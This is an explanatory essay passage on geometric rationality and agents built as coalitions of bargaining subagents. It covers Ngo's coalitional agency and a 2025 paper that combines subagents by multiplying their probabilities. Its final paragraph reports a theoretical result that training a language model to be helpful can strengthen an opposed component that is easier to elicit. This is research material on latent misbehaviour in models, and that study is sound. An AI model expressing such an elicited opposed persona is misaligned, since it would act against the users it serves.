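In LessWrong's user review of posts from 2022, one reviewer saw a "decent probability" that the series was the year's most important contribution, but wasn't confident and didn't know how to confirm or apply its ideas. The reviewer was also sad to have seen so little built on it.

Jan Kulveit, another researcher, also ranked it among the best work of 2022 and supported it with an argument from biology. He argued that evolution had produced the sensible solution, which theorists trained to add then mistook for a cognitive bias. The biological evidence only partly supports this. Kulveit attributed the lack of follow-up to how simply the logarithm relates adding to multiplying, which he thought kept people from noticing how hard the ideas behind them are.

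Others see no need for a new vocabulary. When Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, contrasted expected-utility maximizers with risk-averse agents that maximize money, a commenter pointed out that a Kelly bettor fits both descriptions, since it maximizes expected log wealth. Ngo accepted the correction, though it applies to a lone bettor and he was mainly interested in groups.

### Minds as coalitions

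Ngo has done the most to develop the idea. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another, and names Garrabrant's posts as a significant influence. He was persuaded that the result of this bargaining needn't satisfy the VNM axioms, and asked whether another axiom could replace independence. He suggested the new axiom might have to concern how an agent behaves over time.

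Parties who merge by adding up their utilities have a reason to exaggerate how much they care about an outcome. In 2025, Ngo looked for procedures that reward honesty, such as letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. For the parts of a mind, he suggested prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose plans, and voting to settle values.

Maximizing a product removes part of this problem, because multiplying a party's reported utilities by ten doesn't change which option has the highest product. But parties can still lie about their fallback, as Maya could by pretending she would get 20 dollars without a deal. Ngo expects the Nash solution to remain useful when the subagents bargain over which procedure to adopt.

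Ngo's critics doubt that a coalition has to break the VNM axioms. Suppose Alice and Bob value cake linearly, and their joint resources can make ten cakes for one of them but only eight for the other. Each is equally likely to be the one who can get ten. If they always divide the resources equally, each expects 4.5 cakes. If they agree to give everything to whoever can get ten, each expects five, so one commenter argued that they would happily build an expected-utility maximizer that does this. A geometric maximizer who planned ahead would make the same choice, since $5 \times 5$ is more than $4.5 \times 4.5$. Ngo replied that real deals are less tidy, and that whoever ends up with no cake has a strong incentive to break the agreement.

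Another critic thought that coalitions of bargaining subagents would be unstable, because the subagents could choose a leader at random. Ngo answered that a random leader is far from Pareto optimal. How far depends on the options. For Alice and Bob's cakes, a random leader would waste little or nothing. For Ann and Ben, whoever led would take 1 and leave the other 0, so each would expect 0.5. Both do better under the Nash solution, which gives them 0.577 and 0.667.

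### Multiplying probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) give a more formal theory of subagents in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They don't cite Garrabrant, but they also combine subagents by multiplying. Each subagent is a set of probabilities for outcomes, which represent both what it predicts and what it favors. Its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, because developers train language models to maximize log probabilities. To combine subagents, they take the weighted product of the probabilities for each outcome and rescale the results to add up to 1.

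Suppose two parts of you, with equal weight, both favor staying in tonight. One otherwise prefers the cinema, and the other a concert.

| | Stay in | Cinema | Concert | Cinema lover's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema lover alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Average of the two | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |
| Product of the two | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |

The concert lover's position is the mirror image, so both are better off under multiplying than acting alone, and worse off under averaging. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit some subagents without harming others. Multiplying can't either if there are only two outcomes, but with three or more it can benefit everyone, though for some sets of subagents no choice of weights achieves this.

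The benefit to everyone is less impressive than it sounds, because the theorem compares the combination with subagents that don't maximize their own utility. A subagent gains only if the combination behaves less randomly than the subagent would alone, and by enough to make up for the difference in their tastes. But the subagent could also become less random without a partner. If the cinema lover always stayed in, its expected utility would be −0.105, far better than under the product.

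Another result bears on Garrabrant's hope that grouping wouldn't matter. Replacing a subagent with several whose product is the same and whose weights add up to its own doesn't change how the whole behaves. However, some of those parts may lose from joining the group even if the original subagent benefits.

Lee and colleagues also apply the theory to a reported problem with language models, that training one to be helpful can make it easier to draw out the opposite behavior. They prove that if a benevolent component gains weight while overall behavior stays nearly fixed and similar components don't lose weight, then an opposed component must gain weight too. This follows almost directly from the assumption that behavior stays nearly fixed, since something has to cancel the push toward benevolence. They offer the result as a theoretical baseline and don't identify such components in any actual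 model.
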